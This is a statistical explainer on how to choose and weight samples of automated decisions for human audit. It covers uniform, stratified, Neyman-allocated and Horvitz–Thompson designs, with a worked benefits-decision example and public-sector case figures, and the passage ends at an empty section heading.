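# Stratified and risk-weighted sampling for auditing automated decisions

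## What a sampled audit of automated decisions measures

Stratified and risk-weighted sampling are methods for choosing which of an organisation's automated decisions human reviewers will check. The auditor gives a higher chance of review to decisions that look likely to be wrong, or whose errors would do more harm, whereas a plain random sample gives every decision the same chance. The auditor then corrects for these unequal chances when estimating how often the system errs. Most of the theory comes from survey statistics and is decades older than the systems auditors now apply it to.

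A decision stream is the continuing series of decisions that an automated system makes, such as whether to pay a benefit claim or remove a post. An audit covers a stated period of the stream, such as a month. Some streams are too large to check in full. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires online platforms to file a notice with reasons when they moderate content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded about 3.8 billion such notices in one six-month window in 2026, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. Checking just the automated decisions, at one minute each, would take about 27 million hours. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) start from the same constraint in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, because experts cannot feasibly review every decision an AI agent makes.

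Reviewers can check only a tiny share of decisions when each review means an interview and a look at bank statements. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measures fraud and error this way every year. According to its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), reviewers examined 13,043 claims for the latest estimates, about 0.05% of the claims in payment on the benefits measured. Staff as well as software set those awards, but the measurement problem is the same.

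### Population, sample and review

The target population is the full set of decisions whose error rate the auditor wants to know, and the survey population is the set the auditor can reach. Auditors should examine any gap between the two before calculating an error rate. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) samples claims in payment, so its sample excludes claims it wrongly refused. DWP analysts test how much this omission could affect their estimates. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, their extreme case adds 1.1 percentage points to the estimated underpayment rate, while assuming that refused claims have the same error rate as measured ones adds almost nothing. Similarly, an auditor who samples only a system's approvals can't measure wrongful refusals, however large the sample.

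The auditor draws the audit sample at random from the population. A decision's inclusion probability, written π, is its chance of entering the sample, and it is fixed before review. These probabilities can differ between decisions, but the auditor has to know them. A decision's weight is 1/π, the number of decisions it represents. A decision with a 1 in 500 chance of review represents itself and 499 others.

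The basic calculations assume that a review reveals whether the decision was right. Gibbs and colleagues explicitly assume that the auditor sees the truth about every reviewed decision and nothing about the rest. Real reviewers make mistakes, and when errors are rare, even a few false alarms can greatly inflate the measured error rate. Suppose 0.46% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch all of these but also mark 0.5% of the correct ones as wrong. The apparent error rate is then about 0.96%, more than double the true one, and a larger sample will not bring it down. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, classes such faults as non-sampling errors, which would remain even in a survey of the whole population.

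What counts as an error also depends partly on the rules. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) assumes fraud when a claimant fails to supply evidence and loses the claim. It recently began checking the evidence of claimants who later return to Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, and it now removes the assumed fraud when that evidence holds up. DWP statisticians estimate that this change alone reduced the previous year's fraud figure by £130 million.

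### Three kinds of error rate

Auditors usually want more than one number from the same reviews. The simplest is the error rate per decision. Write N for the number of decisions in the population, and let yᵢ be 1 if decision i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The rate is

p = (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

A harm-weighted error rate measures how much damage wrong decisions do. For payments, the auditor divides the pounds paid in error by all the pounds paid. The result can be far from the share of decisions that were wrong, as figures in the DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) show. The department overpaid 21 in every 100 Universal Credit claims, but the overpayments came to 8.5% of spending on the benefit, because many of the awards were only partly wrong. It paid 7 in 100 State Pension claims incorrectly, but overpaid only 0.2% of the money and underpaid 0.3%. The right rate depends on what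 it is for. A person whose pension is wrong may care about the share of claims with errors, and a finance ministry about the share of money. A sample designed to estimate one rate may estimate the other poorly.

A rate within a group is the sum over one part of the population, such as a region, an age group or a band of risk scores, divided by the size of that part. Estimating these rates takes more reviews than people expect, because a sample drawn from the whole population includes few cases from a small group.

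### A month of benefit decisions

The benefits example, an invented case, illustrates these quantities. A system makes 1,000,000 benefit decisions in a month and gives each one a risk score before any review. The organisation can review 2,000 of them. The scores fall into three bands. For each band, the table shows the true number of errors, which the auditor does not know, and the number the auditor would find on average in a uniform sample of 2,000.

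| Score band | Decisions | Share wrong | Wrong decisions | Reviews in a uniform sample | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 180,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 360 | 3.6 |
| Low | 800,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.46% | 4,600 | 2,000 | 9.2 |

In the uniform sample, every decision has π = 2,000/1,000,000 = 0.002 and so a weight of 500. The auditor estimates the month's errors by adding up the weights of the errors found. Nine errors give 9 × 500 = 4,500, or 0.45% of decisions. One more error in the sample would raise the estimate to 5,000, so the estimate is coarse.

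Bias and variance describe how an estimate would behave if the sample were drawn repeatedly from the same month. Bias is the difference between the average of the resulting estimates and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and the standard error is its square root, in the same units as the estimate. The estimate from a uniform sample has no bias, because a wrong decision enters the sum with probability π and counts 1/π when it does, so it contributes one error on average, wherever in the stream it occurs. Statisticians call such an estimate design-unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over repeated draws whatever the pattern of errors. The argument also holds when π differs between decisions, which is the idea behind the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of 1952.

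The standard error of the uniform sample, for n reviews, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.0046 × 0.9954/2,000) ≈ 0.0015,

or 0.15 percentage points. (Drawing without replacement from a finite month shrinks it by about a thousandth part, too little to matter here.) A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about ±0.30 points. Around the true rate of 0.46% that is a range from 0.16% to 0.76%, or from roughly 1,600 wrong decisions to 7,600. An organisation that wanted ±0.10 points would need about 17,000 reviews, because precision grows only with the square root of the sample.

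The 95% describes the procedure that produces the intervals. The ONS explains that if 20 random samples were drawn and an interval computed from each, 19 of the intervals on average would contain the true value. Its guide also refers to a 95% chance that the truth lies between two particular limits. This reading is common but looser, because once the auditor has computed the limits, they either contain the true rate or they do not.

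Coverage is how often the interval contains the true value over repeated samples. When errors are rare, it can differ from the stated confidence level. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing the test sets that developers use to score AI models, reports exact calculations for a population of 1,000 items with few discrepancies. Coverage was 91.3% for an audit of 50 items, 94.7% for 200 items and 95.0% for 500.

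In the benefits example, the usual interval covers the true error rate about 94.5% of the time, close to the stated 95%, but nearly all its misses are too low. If the sample contains only four errors, the estimate is 0.20%, the standard error computed from those four is also small, and the interval ends just below 0.40%, short of the true rate. Almost 5% of samples contain four errors or fewer, while fewer than 1% give an interval wholly above the true rate. When this audit misleads, it therefore usually makes the system look better than it is. *CleanScore* recommends a more cautious interval whenever fewer than 30 of the sampled items show a discrepancy, and nine errors is well below that threshold. With nine errors, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from about 0.21% to 0.85%.

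The uniform sample is nearly useless for estimating the error rate in a single band. The high band gets 40 reviews, so the estimate of its 10% error rate is uncertain by about ±9 percentage points. The low band gets 1,600 of the 2,000 reviews, but about one in five samples of that size would contain no errors.

### Why the highest scores alone cannot give the total

Four fifths of the review effort goes to decisions with almost no errors. To find more errors, the auditor could review only the decisions that score highest. If the auditor draws all 2,000 reviews at random from the high band, reviewers find about 200 errors instead of nine, and the organisation can correct them.

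The audit does not measure the month's overall error rate. The rate among reviewed decisions is 10%, while the month's is 0.46%, and applying 10% to the whole stream would give 100,000 errors instead of 4,600. The auditor can estimate the errors in the high band, at 2,000 give or take 250, but the other 2,600 lie outside it. Those decisions had no chance of being selected (π = 0), so the weight 1/π is undefined for them. Similarly, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) note in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that an auditor who looks mostly at a language model's low-confidence outputs under-represents the errors among confident ones.

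No formula can give an estimate of total errors that is right on average in every month if the audit covers only the high band. A second month could be identical except that 1% of the low band is wrong instead of 0.1%, which would raise the total from 4,600 errors to 11,800. The audit would produce the same results with the same probabilities in both months, so any estimator computed from those results would have the same average in both and could not be right on average for both totals.

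Choi and colleagues also derive bounds from the reviewed cases alone, ignoring how they were chosen. In the benefits example, these bounds are very wide. If 2,000 reviews find 200 errors, the month contains at least 200 wrong decisions and at most 998,200. The bounds for the uniform sample are equally wide, since nine errors in 2,000 reviews could mean anywhere from 9 to 998,009 wrong decisions. The uniform audit's narrow interval comes from the random draw, which gave every decision a known, nonzero chance of selection.

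Survey statisticians sometimes leave out part of a population on purpose, which they call cut-off sampling. For example, Statistics Canada's monthly manufacturing survey excludes the establishments that make up the bottom 2% of shipments (Benedetti, Bee and Espa, 2010, *A Framework for Cut-off Sampling in Business Survey Design*). *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling* notes that the estimates are biased because the excluded units have no chance of selection, so the statistician makes an assumption about those units. Benedetti and colleagues analyse the case where the total for the excluded part is assumed to be a fixed ratio of the total for the rest, with the ratio taken from earlier data. The bias then depends entirely on how far the earlier ratio is from the current one.

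A biased estimate based on a decent guess can be more accurate than a very noisy unbiased one. In the benefits example, the true ratio of errors outside the high band to errors inside it is 1.3. Suppose an old audit suggested 1.0. The auditor would double the 2,000 errors in the high band and report 4,000, which is 600 too few, with a 95% interval of about ±500 that excludes the true total. Yet the estimate's root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, is about 650 decisions, compared with about 1,500 for the uniform sample.

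Nothing in the audit tests the guess. The second month had 11,800 errors, but the auditor would still report about 4,000. An automated system can suddenly start to fail on cases it scores as safe, which nobody is reading, whereas manufacturers' shipments change slowly and the excluded plants are small by design. The auditor also cannot simply rely on the score to estimate errors in the unread cases. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions that combine text and images, Choi and colleagues found that all eight models were overconfident on average, with stated confidence exceeding accuracy by as much as 59.6 percentage points.

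*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office (NAO), describes targeted reviews of 1.15 million Universal Credit claims between August 2022 and March 2025. In 2024–25, reviewers found 20% of the targeted cases incorrect, compared with 24% in the random sample used for the annual statistics. The targeted rate was therefore not an upper limit on the rate across all claims, even though targeted cases might be expected to be worse than average. The department told the NAO that the two rates are hard to compare because the targeted reviews look for higher-value errors, whereas the random sample includes any error above 10p, so the share of cases found incorrect depends on what reviewers look for as well as on how common errors are.

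Appeals have a similar defect. Platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), but users choose which decisions to contest, so the count omits errors that nobody noticed.

Many designs lie between the uniform sample and the high-band audit. To keep errors from going unreviewed, Gibbs and colleagues send every decision below a confidence threshold to an expert and spot-check the others with a small fixed probability, so every decision has some chance of review. An auditor who wants an error rate can do something similar with the three bands, reviewing a large share of the high band at a small weight per review and a small share of the low band at a large one. Neyman allocation (1934) is a rule for dividing the reviews among the bands. How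 far can the auditor shift reviews towards likely errors and still estimate the error rate across all 1,000,000 decisions without bias and with a standard error below 0.15 points?

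## Strata and Neyman's allocation rule, from 1934

The auditor can shift many reviews from one group of decisions to another, as long as they select decisions at random within each group. Statisticians call such a group, which might be a band of risk scores, a stratum. The auditor samples each stratum at its own rate. In 1934, the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for setting those rates, in a paper mainly about whether samples should be random.

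Many statisticians then thought that samples need not be chosen at random. Brewer recounts in a history of survey sampling that the International Statistical Institute resolved in 1925 to accept purposive selection alongside random sampling. In purposive selection, statisticians choose whole districts whose averages on known characteristics match those of the country. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani used this method to preserve part of Italy's 1921 census, choosing 29 of 214 districts. Their sample matched the country's averages on the seven characteristics they had balanced, but often matched poorly on others. It matched the distributions of values even less well, including for those seven characteristics.

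Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that such estimates assume the unknown quantity varies linearly with the known one, an assumption nobody can test without a much larger inquiry. He plotted income against birth rate for the Italian districts, and the relationship was far from linear. He wanted confidence intervals that hold at their stated rate whatever the population looks like, and random sampling within strata provides them if the samples are large. He also advised keeping the sampled units small, and compared sampling a few huge districts to staking £100 on a single bet. An auditor who reviews every decision from a few randomly chosen days takes a similar risk.

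### The stratified estimate

Write N_h for the number of decisions in stratum h, W_h = N_h/N for its share of the stream, n_h for the reviews it gets and p̂_h for the share of those reviews that find an error. The stratified estimate of the overall error rate is

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h.

Every decision in stratum h is sampled with probability π = n_h/N_h, so its weight is N_h/n_h. The rate observed in each stratum's sample is correct on average, so the weighted sum is also correct on average. This holds even if the scores that define the strata are useless, because the scores affect only how the reviews are distributed. The auditor has to know the size of each stratum and sample at least one decision from it.

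The auditor samples the strata independently, so their variances add up:

V = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h, where S_h² = p_h(1 − p_h).

S_h is the standard deviation of the outcomes within stratum h, and p_h is its true error rate. (As before, this ignores the correction for sampling without replacement.)

The simplest way to divide n reviews is proportional allocation, which sets n_h = nW_h. In the benefits example, the three bands get exactly 40, 360 and 1,600 reviews, which a uniform sample would give them only on average. This removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between the bands, Σ W_h(p_h − p)², so apart from rounding it never does worse than a uniform sample. But here it cuts the variance by only 4%. Although the high band's error rate is a hundred times the low band's, 90% of its decisions are still right, so a decision's band is a weak predictor of whether it is wrong.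 *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (Norris, 2018) cites a similar finding by King and Madansky that stratifying financial claims with proportional allocation helps most when error rates are high.

### Neyman allocation

The larger gain comes from sampling the strata at different rates. Let A = Σ W_hS_h. Neyman rearranged the variance into a form equivalent to

V = A²/n + Σ n_h (W_hS_h/n_h − A/n)²,

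which the reader can check by multiplying out the square. The first term doesn't depend on how the auditor divides the reviews. The second is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero when W_hS_h/n_h is the same in every stratum. The best allocation is therefore

n_h = n × W_hS_h / A,

with reviews proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. The variance is then A²/n.

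In the benefits example, the standard deviations are 0.300, 0.099 and 0.032 for the high, medium and low bands. Multiplying each by its band's share of the stream gives 0.0060, 0.0179 and 0.0253, which sum to 0.0492. The table compares the resulting allocation with some others. The effective sample size is the number of uniformly sampled reviews that would give the same precision.

| Allocation | High | Medium | Low | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size | Errors found on average |
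|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample (average split) | 40 | 360 | 1,600 | 0.151 | 2,000 | 9 |
| Proportional | 40 | 360 | 1,600 | 0.148 | 2,090 | 9 |
| Neyman | 244 | 728 | 1,028 | 0.110 | 3,780 | 33 |
| Equal | 667 | 667 | 666 | 0.122 | 3,060 | 74 |
| Mostly high band | 1,150 | 350 | 500 | 0.149 | 2,060 | 119 |

With Neyman allocation, 2,000 reviews are as informative as about 3,780 uniform ones, even though more than half of the 2,000 go to the low band. A decision in the high band is a hundred times as likely to be wrong as one in the low band, but only about nine and a half times as likely to be reviewed. This is because the review rate is proportional to the standard deviation, which grows roughly with the square root of the error rate. Neyman discussed a similar case in a survey of Polish workers. He advised against routinely leaving out districts where workers were rare,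 since those districts could together hold as many workers as the others. In the benefits example, the low band holds 800 of the 4,600 errors.

The auditor can assign many more reviews to the decisions most likely to be wrong than Neyman's rule suggests. With 1,150 reviews in the high band, the standard error is still just under 0.15 points, and reviewers find about 119 errors instead of nine. Each review in the low band then represents 1,600 decisions.

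### The cost of a wrong allocation

The second term of Neyman's formula is the variance that a wrong allocation adds. Write n_h* for the optimal number of reviews in stratum h and n_h for the number used. Dividing the second term by the minimum variance A²/n gives Cochran's loss formula, named after the statistician William Cochran:

(V − V_min)/V_min = (1/n) Σ (n_h − n_h*)²/n_h.

For the equal split, the sum is about 470, and dividing by 2,000 gives a loss of 23%. Proportional allocation gives a loss of 81%, nearly two thirds of which comes from the high band, which gets 40 reviews instead of 244. The number of reviews used is in the denominator, so giving a stratum far too few reviews increases the loss more than giving it too many.

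Splitting the sample equally between strata can also be almost optimal. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24, with the 16 largest cities in one stratum and the other 48 in another. The standard error is 2,365,000 people for a simple random sample, 1,372,000 for proportional allocation and 1,044,000 for 12 cities from each stratum. The large cities' populations vary about three times as much as the others', and there are a third as many large cities, so Neyman's rule also gives about 12 from each stratum.

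Elsewhere an equal split can do worse than no stratification. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, using 200 reviews and strata based on the model's stated confidence. The root mean squared error was 4.56 percentage points for an equal split, 2.46 for proportional allocation and 2.41 for Neyman allocation with the true variances. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points. The confidence scores were bunched together, so the equal split put many of the reviews in strata with few answers. Neyman's rule gained little over proportional allocation because about 19% of all answers were wrong, and at error rates like that, standard deviations differ much less between strata than in the benefits example.

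Allocations can also become inefficient when the system changes. Suppose the auditor uses the Neyman split of 244, 728 and 1,028 in the second month described earlier, when 1% of the low band is wrong. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is 0.26 points, compared with 0.24 for a uniform sample. Neyman warned that adjusting the allocation wrongly can give a larger variance than proportional sampling, and he recommended proportional allocation when a survey has to serve many purposes or its later uses are unknown.

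An allocation between the proportional and the Neyman split protects against this with a modest increase in variance. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* (2018), a study in Statistics Canada's journal, examines such allocations and finds that the usual halfway point is not always the most effective. In the benefits example, the halfway point is 142, 544 and 1,314 reviews. Its variance is 10% above the minimum in the ordinary month and 3% below that of a uniform sample in the bad one. An auditor who doesn't fully trust the score should probably accept this trade-off.

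Reviews can also differ in cost. If one review in stratum h costs c_h, Cochran shows that the best n_h is proportional to W_hS_h/√c_h. If a stratum's cases take four times as long to check, and so cost four times as much, it should get half as many reviews relative to the other strata as it would if costs were equal.

### Choosing the strata

The auditor can define strata by anything recorded for every decision before review. Risk scores are an obvious choice for estimating an error rate, because they are meant to separate decisions with different chances of being wrong. Strata based on case type can be more practical if different teams review different benefits, and they guarantee some reviews of each type. Strata based on demographic group can likewise guarantee some reviews of small groups.

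If the auditor wants to estimate the amount of money paid in error, S_h becomes the standard deviation of the pounds in error, and strata based on payment size work better. The rule may then allocate more reviews to a stratum than it has payments. Suppose the errors in 100 large back-payments have a standard deviation of £12,000, while those in the other 999,900 payments have one of £20. Of 2,000 reviews, Neyman's rule would allocate 113 to the large payments. The auditor reviews all 100 and divides the other 1,900 reviews among the rest. Statisticians call a stratum that is reviewed in full a take-all stratum. Each payment in it has π = 1 and a weight of one, and the stratum adds no sampling error.

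Rhyne and Pfaffenberger write in *Construction of Strata Boundaries in Tax Auditing* that take-all strata are customary in tax audits. These strata also make the remaining amounts less skewed. In one set of 20,000 records worth $74.5 million, setting aside everything above $50,000 reduced the skewness from about 60 to 10.

For the remaining boundaries, auditors often use a rule that Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published in 1959. The auditor divides the range of scores or amounts into many narrow classes of equal width, counts the cases in each and takes the square root of each count. The auditor then sets the boundaries so that they divide the sum of these square roots into equal parts. For example, seven classes with 3,600, 900, 900, 400, 400, 100 and 100 cases have square roots of 60, 30, 30, 20, 20, 10 and 10, a total of 180. To make three strata, each should get 60, so the first class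 forms one stratum, the next two form another and the last four form the third.

The rule makes W_hS_h roughly equal across strata. If cases are spread evenly within a stratum of width d, at a density of f cases per unit, the stratum's size is fd and its standard deviation is proportional to d. Their product is proportional to fd², which is the square of d√f, the quantity the rule equalises. Neyman's rule allocates reviews in proportion to W_hS_h, so each stratum then gets about the same number. This offers a rationale for a common practice that Rhyne and Pfaffenberger describe, in which tax auditors draw the same number of items, often 100 or 300, from every stratum except the take-all one.

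The argument concerns the spread of the amounts or scores, but an auditor cares about the spread of the errors. Norris points out that when each claim is either entirely valid or entirely invalid, the disallowed amounts cluster at zero however evenly the claims are spread, so the rule may not give the best boundaries. For a plain error rate, S_h depends only on how common errors are in the stratum, and the width of a score band matters only if the error rate changes across it. Hedlin notes in *A Procedure for Stratification by an Extended Ekman Rule* that the boundaries also depend on the number of classes, for which no theory gives a best value. He adds that this may not matter much in practice, because the variance usually changes little near the best boundaries.

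A few strata give most of the reduction in variance. With Neyman allocation in the benefits example, two strata (the low band and everything else) cut the variance by 40% compared with a uniform sample, and the three bands cut it by 47%. Splitting the low band into halves with error rates of 0.05% and 0.15% increases the cut only to 49%. Rhyne and Pfaffenberger used six strata, including the take-all stratum, for most of their populations, and describe that number as common practice. Each extra stratum needs at least two reviews before the auditor can estimate its variance, and far more when errors are rare, because a small sample will usually contain none.

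### Guessing the variances when errors are rare

Neyman's rule requires the standard deviations, which depend on the error rates that the audit is meant to measure. The auditor has to guess those rates, but the guess can be rough. If the assumed rate for the low band is four times too high or too low, the variance rises by only about 12%. The increase is small because the standard deviation depends on the square root of the rate, which reduces the mistake, and because the variance changes little near the optimal allocation.

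For amounts of money, the auditor needs an error rate and the list of payments. Norris studies audits of claims to California's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. Suppose a share r of claims is invalid, each invalid claim is invalid in full, and errors are equally likely at every amount. The variance of the disallowed amount is then approximately

r × (mean of the squared claims) − (r × mean claim)².

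The auditor can calculate this before any review. Norris developed such formulas because auditors often can't run a pilot, a small first round of reviews used to plan the main one. A pilot would make the audited organisation pull its records twice.

A pilot can show how common errors are in the riskier strata. Neyman's survey of Polish workers used a pilot of 235 small census districts to measure variation within strata before a main sample of 1,621. *Bayesian Optimal Sample Design for Surveys with Heteroscedasticity* (2026) simulates surveys with a pilot of 15 units in each of five strata, followed by a main sample of 500. Choi and colleagues reviewed ten answers per stratum, which can work when a fifth of the answers are wrong. In the benefits example, ten reviews per band would find no error in the low band 99% of the time, and nearly a third of such pilots would find no error in any band.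 A pilot would need about 3,000 reviews in the low band to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error there, which is more than the whole month's budget.

Estimates from small pilots can also be misleading. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) examines the same problem in experiments, where a researcher divides participants between two groups. With a pilot of 20 and a main round of 1,000, allocating by the estimated variances made the mean squared error 17% to 26% larger than an even split did in three of the simulated settings. These figures are for groups with equal true variances, where an even split is best. With a pilot of 50, the increase in the same settings was 9% to 13%.

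The pilot's reviews also add little to the final estimate. Choi and colleagues explain that pooling the two rounds within a stratum can bias the result, because the pilot's findings determine the size of the second round. Their unbiased estimator counts the errors found in the pilot as they are and uses only the second round to estimate the rest of the stratum. In a stream of a million decisions, the pilot therefore takes reviews away from the second round and adds almost nothing to the estimate directly. If it takes more than about 380 of the 2,000 reviews, even a perfect Neyman allocation of the remainder gives a less precise estimate than an equal split of all 2,000 with no pilot. For a monthly audit, the results of earlier months can supply the guesses with much less extra reviewing.

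Under the Neyman split, the low band gets 1,028 reviews, and in 36% of months reviewers find no error among them. The band's estimated error rate and variance are then both zero. On average in such months, the overall estimate is 0.38% instead of 0.46%, and the calculated standard error is about 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.11. If the auditor puts this zero variance into Neyman's formula for the next month, the low band gets no reviews, so its decisions have π = 0 and later reviews cannot correct the mistake.

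Choi and colleagues avoid an estimated variance of zero by adding half an error to the count and one to the number of reviews. Zero errors in 1,028 reviews then gives an estimated rate of 0.049%, half the true one, and the resulting allocation loses only about 3%. After a pilot of ten, any stratum with no errors gets an estimated rate of 4.5%. If no stratum shows an error, all the estimated standard deviations are equal and the allocation is proportional again, losing nearly all the gain. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead assigns reviews one at a time, each to the stratum where it would reduce the variance most. It replaces the unknown variances with random draws from the range of values plausible given the data so far, so a stratum with no errors yet can still get reviews. A fixed minimum for every stratum is simpler. *Bayesian Optimal Sample Design for Surveys with Heteroscedasticity* sets it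 at four units in its main design, far too few to find errors as rare as those in the low band.

These adjustments help with planning the next audit, but the current month's interval needs its own correction. With no errors in 1,028 reviews, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the low band's error rate is 0.29%. The band makes up 80% of the stream, so it could still contain about 2,300 wrong decisions. Reporting a standard error of zero for the band leaves out this uncertainty.

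## Unequal selection probabilities and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, 1943 to 1952

In a stratified sample, every decision in a band has the same chance of review, although scores within the band can differ widely. An auditor can instead give each decision its own probability of review. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau developed the first theory of this kind of sampling in 1943. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed how to estimate a total from almost any sample drawn with unequal probabilities.

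### Probability proportional to size

Hansen and Hurwitz designed surveys that sampled people within selected geographic areas, which varied greatly in size. They drew one area from each stratum with probability proportional to its size, then sampled within it at a rate that gave everyone in the stratum the same overall chance of selection (Rao, 2005, *Interplay Between Sample Survey Theory and Practice*).

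An auditor could do the same with offices. Suppose three offices made 10,000, 20,000 and 70,000 decisions. The auditor picks one office with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and reviews 50 of its decisions at random. A decision's chance of being reviewed is 0.1 × 50/10,000 = 0.0005 in the smallest office and 0.7 × 50/70,000 = 0.0005 in the largest. The review team has 50 cases whichever office is picked.

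Drawing only one area per stratum gives no valid estimate of the variance. According to *Sampling procedures involving unequal probability selection* (Rao, 1961), survey statisticians therefore commonly drew two or more with replacement, which meant the same area could be drawn twice.

The estimator for draws with replacement works for single decisions too. On each of m draws, the auditor picks decision i with probability qᵢ, where the qᵢ add up to 1. As before, yᵢ is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Y = Σ yᵢ is the total number of errors. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is

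Ŷ = (1/m) Σ yᵢ/qᵢ,

summed over the m draws. One draw gives yᵢ/qᵢ with probability qᵢ, so its average is Σ qᵢ(yᵢ/qᵢ) = Y, and the average of m draws is also Y. The variance is

V = (1/m) Σ qᵢ(yᵢ/qᵢ − Y)²,

summed over the whole population.

If qᵢ were exactly proportional to yᵢ, every ratio yᵢ/qᵢ would equal Y and the variance would be zero. Nobody knows the outcomes in advance, so statisticians use a known size that tracks them. Rao's example is a farm's acreage, which closely tracks its corn production. This is PPS sampling, short for probability proportional to size. (Financial auditors later used monetary amounts as the size.)

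### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

A second review of the same decision adds no information, so sampling without replacement should be more efficient. But each draw then changes the probabilities for the next, which complicates the mathematics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, based their estimator on each decision's inclusion probability πᵢ instead. Their estimator is

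Ŷ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

summed over the reviewed decisions.

To see that the estimator is unbiased, let δᵢ be 1 if decision i enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimator is then Σ δᵢyᵢ/πᵢ over the whole population. Only the δᵢ are random, and the average of δᵢ is πᵢ, so the average of the estimator is Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ = Y. The proof works for any sampling method in which every πᵢ is known and above zero.

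No other fixed weights would make the estimator unbiased. If decision i had weight wᵢ, the estimate would average Σ wᵢπᵢyᵢ over repeated samples, which equals Σ yᵢ for every possible pattern of errors only if wᵢ = 1/πᵢ. R. D. Narain had published the same estimator in 1951, and Rao argues that it should carry Narain's name as well. In 1955 V. P. Godambe considered a wider class of estimators, in which a decision's weight can also depend on which other decisions are in the sample, and proved that no unbiased estimator in that class has the smallest variance for every population.

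A population of four decisions is small enough to list every sample. Decisions A and D are wrong, and B and C are right. The inclusion probabilities are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for D, so the weights are 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and 5. The auditor reviews two decisions, choosing each pair with the probability shown.

| Sample | Probability | Estimated errors | Probability × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
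| A, B | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.5625 |
| A, C | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| A, D | 0.10 | 6.25 | 0.6250 |
| B, C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, D | 0.05 | 5 | 0.2500 |
| C, D | 0.05 | 5 | 0.2500 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.0000 |

The average is exactly 2, the true number of errors, although no single sample gives 2. Most samples give an estimate that is too low, and the few that include D give estimates high enough to bring the average up to 2.

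### Joint inclusion probabilities and Poisson sampling

The variance also depends on which decisions tend to enter the sample together. Write πᵢⱼ for the joint inclusion probability, the chance that decisions i and j are both in the sample. The variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is

V = Σ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ + Σ yᵢyⱼ(πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢπⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different decisions. In the example, the first sum is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. A and D appear together with probability 0.10, less than the 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 that independent selection would give, so the second sum is −0.75. The variance is 3.5.

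To estimate this variance from one sample, Horvitz and Thompson divided each term by the probability of observing it, πᵢ or πᵢⱼ. The result is correct on average but can be negative in a single sample. If B and C were the wrong decisions, the sample B, C would give an estimated variance of −6.8. In 1953 Sen and, separately, Yates and Grundy proposed a different estimator for samples of fixed size. It gives 0.97 for the same sample, and the true variance is 1. This estimator can also be negative in some designs, but not in this one, because no πᵢⱼ exceeds πᵢπⱼ.

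Some designs never select certain pairs of decisions together. For example, an auditor who takes every 500th decision from a month's list, after a random start, never reviews two neighbouring decisions. Aronow and Samii show in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that the variance can't be estimated without bias under such designs. If outcomes can't be negative, the Horvitz–Thompson variance estimate is too high on average. When a sample of every 500th decision contains nine errors, it gives a standard error of about 4,500, as large as the estimated total number of errors.

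Poisson sampling avoids these difficulties. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each decision and sends the decision to review if the number is below πᵢ. The selections are independent, so πᵢⱼ = πᵢπⱼ and the second sum disappears:

V = Σ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ.

The auditor estimates this variance by adding yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ² over the reviewed decisions. *On Variances of Estimators of a Total Population Under Several Procedures* (1976) credits Hurwitz with a short proof for the case where all selection probabilities are equal.

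The disadvantage is that the number of reviews varies. As SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* sets out, its average is Σ πᵢ and its variance is Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). An auditor who plans for 2,000 reviews would usually get between about 1,910 and 2,090. *Sequential Poisson Sampling* warns that with many strata of moderate size, the allocation can end up far from optimal. (Later algorithms can fix the sample size while keeping the probabilities unequal.)

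The varying sample size matters little when the auditor adds up rare errors but a lot when adding up correct decisions. In the benefits example, a uniform Poisson sample estimates the error rate with a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. If the auditor used the same formula to estimate the share of correct decisions, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, because nearly every review adds 500 to the total and the number of reviews fluctuates. Basu's 1971 objection concerned a more extreme failure of the same estimator, in which the selection probabilities were unrelated to the outcomes.

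### Decisions without a score

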